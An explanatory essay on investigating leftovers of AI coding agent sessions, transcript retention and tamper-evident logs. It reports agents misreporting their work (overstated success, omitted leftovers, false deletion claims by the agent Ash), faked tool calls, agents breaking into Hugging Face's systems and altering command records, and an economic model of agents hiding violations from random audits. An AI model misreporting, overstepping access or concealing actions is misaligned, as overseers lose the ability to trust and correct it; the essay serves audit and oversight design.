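Published sources give different locations for the transcripts, so an investigator who relied on only one could wrongly conclude that no transcript existed. *Lab Notes* places them in a "sessions" folder inside each project's folder, while Willison (2025), a software developer, places them directly in the project's folder. The forensic tool documented in IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* avoids this problem by searching every subfolder. It also checks two locations for Claude's desktop app, because the folder's name changed.

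Claude Code and Codex also keep a shorter history of what users typed. The security company Intrinsec reports that Claude Code's history file stores each prompt with its time, project and session identifier, and that the Codex file stores the session identifier, time and text, but not the model's replies. If the full transcript is gone, the history may still connect a request to a session.

Treating every entry in a transcript as a separate event can produce errors. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase that Claude Code wrote in full, and uses the transcripts to find mistakes the agent fixed before saving a version in Git. The raw files contained many duplicates, because Claude Code writes earlier events again each time it compacts a session. An investigator who missed this might think the agent had launched two watchers instead of one. Each event has a unique identifier, so the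 copies are easy to remove.

A harder problem was that some apparent mistakes were deliberate. The agent had broken code to check that a test would fail, then restored it. This produced the same sequence of test results as a real bug, so the researchers could tell the two apart only by reading the agent's commentary. Similarly, a command that stops and restarts the web server could be a repair or a test of whether the watcher works.

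### Investigating the watcher

Suppose the testsite session ran in Claude Code, and on November 30 the user wants to know where everything came from before removing it. A full disk image would be excessive for a busy port, and NIST itself counts effort as a reason to prefer one source over another. A proportionate investigation would go in this order:

1. Leave the web server running. Save the port list, the process list, the watcher's environment and the current time to another drive.
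2. Copy Claude Code's transcripts and history file, because the transcripts have an expiry date.
3. Copy the cron table, the start-up file and the testsite directory in a way that preserves their timestamps.
4. Check the other places where programs arrange to restart.
5. Build the timeline, and look for a transcript that covers 13:58 to 14:05 on November 23.
6. Search that transcript for the exact text of each leftover, then read back to the user's request.

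The fifth step leads to session 7f3a, but the matching time is only a lead. The sixth step supplies the evidence that ties each leftover to the session:

| Leftover | Finding that ties it to session 7f3a | Where the trail may stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watcher | A command that launches watch.sh at 14:02, when the process started | After a reboot, the running copy has a later start time and cron as its origin |
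| Cron line | A command that adds exactly this line | If a downloaded script added the line, the transcript may show only the script's name |
| Start-up file edit | A tool call that writes PORT=8080 to the file | Without the transcript, the line has no author, and any later edit replaces the file's timestamp |
| Storage bucket | A command that creates testsite-logs, matching an entry in the provider's log | If watch.sh is gone, the investigator may not know the name to search for |

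The user's request appears earlier in the transcript, so an investigator can answer all four questions about every leftover. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as instructed by the user, inferred from an ambiguous request, started by the agent on its own, or impossible to determine. The watcher and the cron line count as inferred, since the user asked for a site that stays up. The bucket is harder to classify because nobody asked for stored logs.

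Almost everything in the middle column depends on the transcript. Willison notes that Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which in this case would be around December 23. A user who found the busy port on November 30 would be in time, but one who first noticed the bucket on a bill in January would be too late. A disk image might still contain the deleted transcript, but Walker and colleagues cite research suggesting that solid-state drives, which most laptops now use, may erase most of the data that deleted files leave behind.

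With the transcript gone, the history file might still show that the user asked session 7f3a for a permanent test site shortly before the cluster of changes. That would be good circumstantial evidence, but NIST tells investigators to consider every plausible explanation, and the user could also have asked the agent how to keep a site running and then typed the commands by hand. The shell's command history might show who ran them, since Bash normally saves what a person types at the prompt but not what a harness runs in a non-interactive shell. If the cron command were in that history, the user probably added the line. If it weren't, the agent would be the more likely source, although the command could also be missing because Bash discards its oldest entries once its history file is full.

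## How far an agent's own account of its work can be trusted

Few users will read 97 commands in a transcript when the agent's closing message summarizes the work in a few lines. The agent also writes the notes for the next session. People who rely on notes think such accounts are good enough to work from, while people who want outside records think an agent shouldn't be the main source of evidence about its own actions.

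### Omission, false report and concealment

An agent's account of its work can fail in three ways. An omission leaves out something the reader needed. A false report describes something untrue, such as the deletion of a file that still exists. Concealment is an omission or false report that serves to keep the reader from finding out. The testsite agent's closing message was true but omitted all four leftovers.

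A reader needs a separate list of the session's actions to notice that an agent's report omits something, because nothing in the report is wrong. To tell whether a claim is false, the reader has to know the state of the system when the agent made it. If an agent reports that port 8080 is free, and nine minutes later cron restarts a watcher that uses the port, the report was still true when the agent made it.

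Concealment is the hardest to establish, because the model may have failed to use the correct information even if it was in the agent's context. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the model Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as validated, with all citations resolving. Qwen3.6 had received feedback one round earlier in which a grader reported no matching citations, but that alone doesn't show whether it overlooked the problem or hid it. Better evidence of concealment would be a false answer to a direct question, an altered record, or a stated intent to conceal in the model's reasoning text.

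### What Ash deleted and what remained

Shapira and colleagues describe two cases in which the OpenClaw agent Ash said that information was gone when it wasn't. In the first, Ash wiped its local mail setup, announced "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the emailed password had been deleted, although the email was still on the provider's server.

The mistake then spread. Ash published its version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and another agent put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". Someone checking Ash's claim against that list would have found the same deletion in both, even though it never happened.

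In the second case, Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them objected and, as a test, kept demanding larger concessions. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files and said "the record is gone". But in a separate private conversation, it acknowledged knowing the researcher who complained.

The names were gone from Ash's stored memory files but not from its live context, the text that the harness was still sending to the model. Editing a file doesn't remove text that is already in the context, and resetting the session clears the context but leaves the file alone. The names were probably in other places too:

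| Place | After Ash edited its memory files | What would remove the names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory files | Gone | Nothing further |
| Live context | Still there | Ending or resetting the session |
| Transcript | Probably still there, because OpenClaw saves its conversations | Deleting the transcript and any copies |
| Git history | Still there, because Ash offered to show the lines it had removed | Rewriting the history |

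When challenged, Ash accurately explained the difference between memory and context, which is some evidence against concealment. Shapira and colleagues note that the explanation still looked like evasion after the earlier assurance.

Both of Ash's errors were claims that something no longer existed, which are harder to verify than claims that something exists. An investigator can confirm a cron line by looking at one table, but confirming that "nothing is left" requires checking every possible location. Ash had changed the copies it could reach, but its report covered every copy.

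Promises about future behavior can also be wrong. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to block messages and answered the next person who wrote. A promise to remove the watcher tomorrow would be equally unreliable unless the agent had scheduled the removal.

### How often reports differ from the records

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported.

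They also classified 339 disputed claims from cases where a user challenged an agent and the agent admitted the problem. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check referred to an older version. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started.

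Another agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, but it had added only four, for a total of 10. After the user asked about the number, the agent had to correct it in a project file called STATE.md. Otherwise, a later session could have read the wrong total there and had little reason to count again.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it reached the model. Even by this generous standard, 774 of 1,140 runs were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

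Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. But the researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary sessions.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked agents' claims of success against the state of a database in simulated customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, although the telecom tasks differed in other ways. The rate was much higher in a second test, which used older models such as GPT-4o.

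*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done, so its sample includes only problems that developers noticed and mentioned.

| Study | Cases counted | Share with a misleading account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews by 12 models | 80.4% |
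| Advani, customer service | 1,730 failed tasks, 8 model families | 35.6% |
| Advani, personal apps | 1,879 failed tasks with an explicit status, 4 older model families | 75.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |

Only the first row includes reports on successful work, so the percentages can't be ranked against each other. Including successful tasks changes Advani's customer-service figure considerably. The agents completed 8,146 tasks and falsely claimed success on 616 others. If they also claimed success on every task they completed, about 7% of their success claims were false.

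An admission of failure seems more trustworthy than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, and even if 13% of admissions were wrong, 21 in a row would be correct about one time in twenty.

None of these studies measured how often agents fail to mention leftovers. Yang and colleagues judged the claims agents made, so the testsite agent's message would have passed. Smyth and colleagues counted one kind of omission, but it concerned files the agent hadn't read rather than things it had created.

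### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI also simulated both models' behavior on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Lower-severity misbehavior, which includes overstating success, was flagged in 19.46% of tasks with Sol and 13.62% with Astra.

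The same card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction, which is closer to concealment than anything in the studies of ordinary coding sessions. Apollo warned against taking much reassurance from the low rate, because its testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test (in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting).

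Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement, but Smyth and colleagues found Fable 5 misleading in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. Both figures can be correct because the tasks differ, but neither measures how often Fable 5 would leave a storage bucket out of a handover note.

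In a later card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. At least in some situations, it more often complied with system prompts to assert claims it knew were false. In its monitoring, Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception by the model.

Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections in real sessions became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate self-reports. The number of inaccurate self-reports per session could therefore have fallen even as their share of objections rose.

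### When two records disagree

A conflict between records can reveal something that neither record shows alone. If a tool call appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the transcript, the cause may be tampering or a crash before the harness saved the call. To tell which, the investigator has to look for further evidence, such as whether other entries from that minute are also missing.

The same approach works for the leftovers in testsite:

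| The agent's account | Conflicting record | Possible explanations | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I stopped the watcher" | The process list shows watch.sh | The command failed, or cron started a new copy | The process's start time |
| "I deleted the bucket" | The provider's bill includes it | The deletion failed, or the charge predates it | The current list of buckets |
| No mention of a cron job | The crontab contains one | The agent omitted it, or someone else added it | The transcript and the user's shell history |

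A transcript can also record actions that never happened. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An auditor with only those transcripts could have mistaken a fake entry for a real action. This is a strong reason to keep a record outside the agent's control.

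An action's absence from a transcript is weak evidence that the agent didn't take it. Tang and colleagues used a model to find possible failures, and a second check rejected almost half of them. One recurring error was blaming the agent for something missing from the log, such as a tool call that the export had left out. Conversely, *AgentSWE* points out that a completed log entry doesn't establish that the workspace reached the intended state.

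Agreement between records is useful only if they have separate origins. If an agent writes the same claim in its closing message, a progress file and a Git commit, the reader has three copies of one account. A separate model reading the transcript may not help much either. Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had really succeeded, measuring how often each would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 50%. On the customer-service tasks, no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen.

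### Why a lost handle does not mean a stopped process

A process handle is the identifier that a harness uses to check or stop a program it started. If the harness restarts and loses its list of handles, a request about a program may return "not found" even if the program is still running. An agent could easily misreport this as "the program is no longer running".

When a harness returns "not found" for a process, it means only that the harness has no entry under that identifier. The process may still be running, because the operating system doesn't depend on the harness's records to keep it running. The agent should therefore report the process's status as unknown, which is how OpenClaw records a durable process that it can no longer find.

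The agent should confirm that the watcher has stopped by searching the machine's process list, then searching again after ten minutes in case cron has started a new copy. Checking port 8080 isn't enough, since the port can be free for a moment while the watcher restarts the web server. An agent running in a container without access to the host's processes can only report that it couldn't check.

### The case for relying on notes anyway

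An agent's notes can still be useful even if they are sometimes wrong, because without them the next session may not think to look. A note is easy to check, often with a single command. As long as the agent checks before it deletes anything, an incorrect note wastes only one check.

Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector needs the session's records, which is a reason to keep them as well as notes. It also checks only what the agent wrote, so it would miss a bucket the agent never mentioned.

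The system cards offer some evidence that newer models will misreport less, but better models won't necessarily solve the problem by themselves. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete reviews. They suggest that training may reward models for appearing to have finished, though their experiment didn't test this.

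The strongest point in favor of notes is that they can record an agent's purpose, which an outside log won't contain if nobody wrote it down. In testsite, the harness log would show the user's request and the command that created the bucket, but not why the agent wanted stored logs, which the user never asked for. Only the agent could have explained that it wanted them to diagnose failures, for example. It would have to do so during the session, because an agent asked a week later, without the old context, could only infer a reason.

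An agent's stated purpose is also hard to verify. Of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 12.4% were faulty technical explanations, and most of these presented an unproven cause as established. A reader should therefore treat the agent's reason for creating the bucket as a useful explanation, but check the transcript before assuming the user approved it.

### A test of notes against outside records

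To settle how much to rely on notes, researchers would need to measure omissions and false reports separately. Let *A* be the set of leftovers that actually exist when a session ends, and *R* the set that the agent reports. Then

omission rate = 1 − |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|

false-report rate = 1 − |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|.

The testsite session left five things running or stored, counting the web server, and the agent mentioned one. The agent's omission rate was 80% and its false-report rate was zero, so it would have scored perfectly in a study that measured only false claims. Similarly, Yang and colleagues argue that rewarding only the absence of false claims during training encourages agents to leave things out. They propose comparing overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work.

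The researchers could build *A* by recording the session from outside and comparing the machine and cloud accounts before and after. They should then ask the agent which of the things it created or changed still exist. If it readily names the other four items, a standing instruction to list leftovers might solve much of the problem. If it denies creating something that its context plainly shows it created, the researchers would have reason to investigate concealment.

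Evaluations of an agent's notes should also count the leftover artifacts that both the notes and an ordinary outside recorder miss. Suppose the notes miss 20% of artifacts and the recorder misses 5%. If the misses are independent, using both would leave 1% undiscovered. If the notes also omit everything the recorder misses, 5% would remain undiscovered. The notes would then not help find any more artifacts, though they could still explain what the recorder found.

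## How long records are kept and who can read or erase them

Records of leftovers are useful only if they still exist when someone looks for them. The storage bucket in testsite has no expiry date, so a record of its origin has to last at least as long as the bucket. Real cases have taken months to surface. Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days, and found one of January's break-ins only in August. If it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the evidence about the tip would have been gone 42 days before anyone looked for it.

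One reason to delete transcripts is that they contain whatever passed through the agent's tools, including source code, passwords and other people's personal data. The longer they stay on a disk, the more of this a thief can take at once.

### What a transcript exposes

Anthropic warns that if a command prints a password, Claude Code saves it unencrypted in the transcript. File permissions stop other accounts on the machine from reading the transcript, but they don't stop a malicious program running under the user's own account.

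The blogger at rentierdigital.xyz worried about this kind of program being installed unnoticed as part of other software. The blogger kept passwords in a vault and had rules barring the agent from reading sensitive files, but still found 600 secrets in plain text on a machine with 1.1 GB of Claude Code transcripts. This is one person's experience, but the cause is general. A program that needs a password has to get it from the vault, and may then print it.

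*Sharing Claude transcripts* describes a company that collects its staff's Claude Code sessions in a shared library behind the company login, so that colleagues can learn from one another's prompts. The library would also help an auditor, because its copies don't depend on one employee's laptop. But anyone with a login can then read a password that appears in a transcript, and deleting the original transcript leaves the library's copy in place.

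### Claude Code's retention rules

By default, Claude Code keeps a transcript for 30 days after its last use. The user can change this period, but the minimum is one day, and a setting of zero produces an error. Willison, who dislikes the default, set the period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

The automatic clean-up skips several things:

- notes in the agent's automatic memory, although versions before 2.1.228 could delete old files in folders there
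- transcripts of sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude's desktop app, unless the user or an administrator sets a limit
- memory dumps that a user made to diagnose a fault, which contain the full conversation and any passwords the program held

Claude Code also pauses the clean-up if it can't safely determine the retention period, for example because it can't read a settings file. A typo in that file could therefore keep transcripts on disk for months after their owner expected them to be deleted.

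Many sessions also have a scratchpad, a folder for temporary files and helper scripts. Claude Code deletes it together with the session's transcript, so these files normally don't remain after the record of them is gone. If the testsite agent had put watch.sh there, the clean-up would have removed the script. The running watcher might have continued for a while, but once it stopped, cron would have had no script to restart.

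The "claude purge" command deletes a project's transcripts, automatic memory, file snapshots and matching lines in the prompt history. It leaves the scratchpad, cron jobs and cloud accounts in place. A user who purged testsite to tidy up would erase most of the evidence about the watcher, but the watcher would keep running.

Claude Code can also run without writing a transcript. An environment variable turns off transcripts and prompt history in every mode, and a command-line option turns off saving for a single scripted run. Often nobody watches a scripted run, so turning off its transcript may remove the only record of what it did.

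### Complaints about silent deletion

In 2026, users complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that old conversations had disappeared without warning, according to dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*, which retells a story from The Register. No deletion deadline had appeared during installation or the first run. One user still had the code and its Git history but had lost the discussion of its design and debugging. Another said that in research work this context was the main result.

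Anthropic replied that the 30-day limit was a security measure that had been part of Claude Code since its launch. It said that keeping transcripts indefinitely would leave code and credentials exposed, and that 30 days balanced that risk against the need to recover recent work. It also pointed out that the documentation states the limit.

Both sides have a point, and they were mostly arguing about different things. Anthropic defended how long it kept transcripts, while many users objected that transcripts were deleted without notice. A warning a few days before deletion would have addressed much of the complaint without keeping any transcript longer.

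A more serious fault for an audit is that Claude Code apparently keeps no list of what it deleted. An investigator who finds no transcript for November 23 can't tell whether the clean-up removed it, someone erased it, or no session took place. A one-line record of each deletion, with the session's identifier and dates, would settle this without exposing passwords.

One user also found that Claude Code chooses which transcripts to delete by each file's modification time rather than the last activity recorded inside it. If a backup program restores a transcript with an old date, Claude Code can delete it at the next start. Anyone restoring transcripts for an investigation can avoid this by putting them in a different folder.

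### When the watcher outlives its record

Other agents count the retention period from a different point or have no time limit. In *上個月的 Claude Code 對話不見了？*, a post on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, lollapalooza (2026) reports that Codex had no age limit for its session files on November 27, 2026. A setting that appears to limit their size applies only to the history of typed prompts. The author's Codex folder had reached 27 GB in three months, and about half of that was session files. The author runs many automated tasks every day, so most people's folders will grow more slowly.

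Coder Agents, which runs coding agents on a company's own servers, deletes a conversation only after someone or an automatic rule has archived it. Coder's *Data Retention* gives a default of 30 days between archiving and deletion. Claude Tag, which people use by mentioning @Claude in a workplace chat, has no automatic limit on how long records are kept during its beta. Anthropic archives sessions that Claude stops using and keeps their full transcripts.

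The agent in testsite made its last change at 14:05 on November 23, 2026. If the session ended then, its transcript would last until these dates:

| Agent and setting | When the transcript disappears |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, one-day minimum | From November 24 |
| Claude Code, default | From December 23 |
| Claude Code, session last used in the desktop app | No date by default |
| Codex | No date |
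| Coder Agents, default | 30 days after archiving |
| Claude Tag, during the beta | No automatic date |
| Any agent with transcripts turned off | There is no transcript |

Claude Code's deletion dates are the earliest possible, because the clean-up runs when the program starts. Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* reports that the oldest surviving transcript on one machine was exactly 30 days old. If the user in our example doesn't open Claude Code over the holidays, the testsite transcript survives until they first open it in January. Resuming the old session on November 30 would move the earliest deletion date to December 30, but reading the file would not change it.

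The user probably won't notice the bucket before the default deadline, because the November bill covers only eight days of storage and may come to a few cents. The first bill for a full month arrives in early January.

### Copies that the provider holds

The company that runs the model may have its own copy of the conversation, which it deletes on a separate schedule. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists OpenAI's published default retention period for its developer interface as 30 days, or zero for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* that when someone with a consumer account deletes a conversation, it will remove the conversation from its storage within 30 days.

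Safety concerns have lengthened some of these periods. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for organizations that previously had a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company needs the prompts and outputs for trust and safety work. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company relaxed the rule in November, so enterprise customers can now keep this material on their own servers. The records are still kept, but the change affects who can read them.

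An organization's retention setting may also cover less than its administrators expect. Enterprise customers can choose how long to keep chats, with a minimum of 30 days, but Anthropic says this setting doesn't apply to features that run Claude Code in the cloud. An administrator who chose two years because of an expected audit would need another way to keep records of those sessions.

### How a log can reveal tampering

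Keeping a record for longer also gives people and agents more time to alter it. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets a reader detect the change. The usual method is a hash chain. As with a disk image, any change to a text changes its hash, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same one. The log stores a hash with each entry, computed with a hash function *H* from that entry and the previous hash:

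*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, the symbol ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Three entries from testsite might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:01 wrote watch.sh | 4b1e |
| 2 | 14:03 added a cron line | 90c7 |
| 3 | 14:05 set PORT=8080 | d25a |

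If someone changes entry 2 to "14:03 listed the cron jobs", a reader who recomputes its hash from 4b1e and the new text gets 17f0, which doesn't match the stored 90c7. If the editor then replaces 90c7 with 17f0, entry 2 passes the check, but entry 3 fails because its hash was computed from 90c7.

The editor can then recompute every later hash in the chain, which makes the forged log consistent. To detect the forgery, a reader needs a copy of the latest genuine hash, d25a, from somewhere the editor couldn't reach.

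Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone removes entry 3 and its hash, entries 1 and 2 still match, and the log looks as though the session ended at 14:03. Again, only a reader who holds d25a can tell that something is missing. A harness could send its latest hash to another machine every minute, so that an agent could remove at most the last minute of entries unnoticed. The hashes would not reveal the entries' content, so this safeguard is suitable for private records.

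A hash chain might seem to rule out deleting old transcripts, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The log can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain:

*e*ᵢ = (time, session, *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *x*ᵢ))

where *x*ᵢ is the full text and *r*ᵢ is a random number stored with it. After 30 days the harness deletes both, and the chain still passes every check. The random number matters because someone could otherwise guess a short text such as "PORT=8080", compute its hash and confirm the guess. Anyone who kept an authorized copy of the text and the number could still prove that the copy is genuine.

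None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If the harness logs a faked tool call, the chain preserves it. The chain also can't show an action that nobody logged or establish who wrote an entry. Nian and colleagues argue that a system has to authenticate its agents to one another before anyone can use its records to assign responsibility.

### Why more audits can mean better concealment

Records are worth keeping only if somebody checks them, and checking everything takes a lot of resources. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) ask when random checks are enough. In their economic model, a provider sets an agent's objective, including its penalties, and the chance of an audit. The agent then chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it chooses the unauthorized action, it also decides how much effort to put into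 hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history.

A simplified version shows the main result. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a violation, *c* the cost of hiding it, *p* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the violation, and *S* the penalty. The agent's expected gain is then

*g* − *c* − *pdS*.

Suppose the penalty is 40. An audit always detects an open violation, but hiding it cuts the chance of detection to 20% and reduces the agent's payoff by 3. One agent would gain 3 from a violation and another would gain 10.

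| | 5% of tasks audited | 20% of tasks audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that gains 3 | Violates openly (expected gain 1) | Obeys |
| Agent that gains 10 | Violates openly (expected gain 8) | Violates and hides it (expected gain 5.4) |
| Share of violations caught | 5% | 4% |

Quadrupling the audits deters the first agent but leads the second to hide its violations. If each agent has 100 opportunities, violations fall from 200 to 100, while the expected number of catches falls from 10 to 4. A manager who saw only the catches would think violations had fallen by 60%, when they had fallen by 50%.

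A larger penalty can make up for rare audits. To deter the second agent in this example, *p* must be at least (*g* − *c*)/(*dS*) for each way of acting. A penalty of 40 therefore requires auditing 87.5% of tasks, but auditing fewer than 1% is enough if the penalty is 4,000. Employers can't impose unlimited fines on people, but Gans and Holden point out that a provider writes an AI agent's training objective and can set much higher penalties in it.

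The result depends on the evidence surviving. If the agent could erase every trace at a cost of 3, *d* would be zero and its expected gain would be 7, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits. The result also depends on the agent being unable to learn in advance which tasks will be audited. If it could find out at a cost of 2, it would violate only when no audit was coming, with an expected gain of 10(1 − *p*) − 2. The provider would then have to audit at least 80% of tasks to deter violations, whatever the penalty.

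Gans and Holden apply the model to OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Some of those agents tried to make their command records show actions they hadn't taken, but the evidence of the main violation survived. The paper instead attributes the failures to the agents' incentives. The agents could lose at most the credit for a task they probably couldn't solve honestly, and the grader was fixed in advance, so they had reason to investigate it. Giving an agent credit for stopping when it can't finish a task legitimately would reduce what it gains by cheating.

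The paper's result is theoretical, and *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) rightly describes it as a prediction rather than a measured failure rate. The model assumes that the agent correctly estimates the chance of an audit and that the penalty changes which action it prefers, but training might not produce that change in preference. An agent may also give up nothing by hiding something if it uses the provider's computers to do so, which would make concealment more attractive than in the example.

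An ordinary transcript can fail the model's first condition because some coding agents can rewrite their own transcripts. Automatic deletion causes a similar problem even if the agent does nothing. If auditors select a November session in February and its transcript has been deleted, a violation is as hard to detect as if the agent had erased the transcript itself. Audits of full transcripts therefore have to take place within the retention period. The testsite agent wasn't hiding anything, so the model does little to explain its motives, but an audit by December 23 could still have found the bucket.

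Reading the evidence can also cost more than storing it. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to analyze transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, along with 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do this, which is more than most companies would spend to investigate an unexplained cron job.

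### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for certain purposes on a list, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, and some safety components of regulated products. Three of its articles matter here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The design of the system, for which the provider answers | The system must be able to log relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
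| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or market it under their name | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system professionally | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the start to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company planning its retention periods should check the amended Act for the date that applies to it.

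Most coding agents fall outside these articles when they do ordinary programming. The user who wanted a test website would have no duty to keep the transcript, and someone using an agent for a personal project isn't a deployer under the Act. If a company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the duties could apply. Claude Code's 30-day default would then be too short for any transcript that served as the required log, because a log from November 23, 2026 would have to be kept for six months, until May 23, 2027. The Act doesn't require the log to contain every prompt and file, though, so a shorter record of events might be enough.

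By contrast, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may collect only the personal data it needs and keep it in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed time limit. People can ask an organization to erase data about them, but it can refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. The AI Act allows other laws, data-protection law in particular, to change its six-month minimum.

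An organization can't cite the AI Act to keep every transcript forever, or the GDPR to delete every log after a month. It has to decide what each record is for, which can be difficult. When a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* asked the agent Ash to erase personal details, the transcript and Git history probably still held those details, but they were also the best evidence of what Ash had done.

Records may matter more for agents than for other software because agents' other safeguards are weaker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents. It also concedes that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine an agent's main benefit, which is working without supervision.

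### Short-lived transcripts and a longer-lived index

The best privacy proposal is to avoid collecting secrets. A harness can block the agent from reading password files, strip known passwords from command output before saving it, and delete the rest within weeks. The 600 secrets on the blogger's machine suggest that blocking alone isn't enough, so the deletion deadline still matters.

Darinor proposes that organizations keep their own audit trail instead of relying on the provider's. The harness would save the model's context, where that material came from, and a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, all in storage that the agent can't rewrite. Auditors could answer more questions with this record than with any other proposed here. But a full copy of the context includes any passwords in it, and moving the copy to safer storage reduces the risk of a leak without eliminating it.

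The two sides could agree on deleting full transcripts early and keeping a small index of lasting actions. Most of what makes a transcript dangerous is the contents of files and the output of commands, and an investigator needs little of that to connect a bucket to a session. For testsite, the index could be this short:

```
Session 7f3a, 2026-11-23, directory ~/testsite
Request: keep a test website running on port 8080
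13:58  created bucket     testsite-logs
14:01  wrote file         ~/testsite/watch.sh
14:02  started process    watch.sh
14:03  added cron line    runs every 10 minutes
14:05  changed setting    PORT, in the shell start-up file
Transcript: deleted 2026-12-23 by the automatic clean-up
```

This record takes up less than a kilobyte. In January, a user puzzled by the bill could search for "testsite-logs" and find the session, the request and four other things to check. The last line records that a transcript existed and why it is gone.

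The index shouldn't have a fixed deadline for deleting lines, because leftovers last for different lengths of time. Coder keeps an attached file as long as any conversation refers to it. An index could similarly keep each line until a check confirms that the leftover is gone, plus perhaps 90 days in case of a dispute. The line for a bucket that lasted three years would stay for at least three years, while a temporary file's line would be deleted within months. Any minimum period set by law would also apply.

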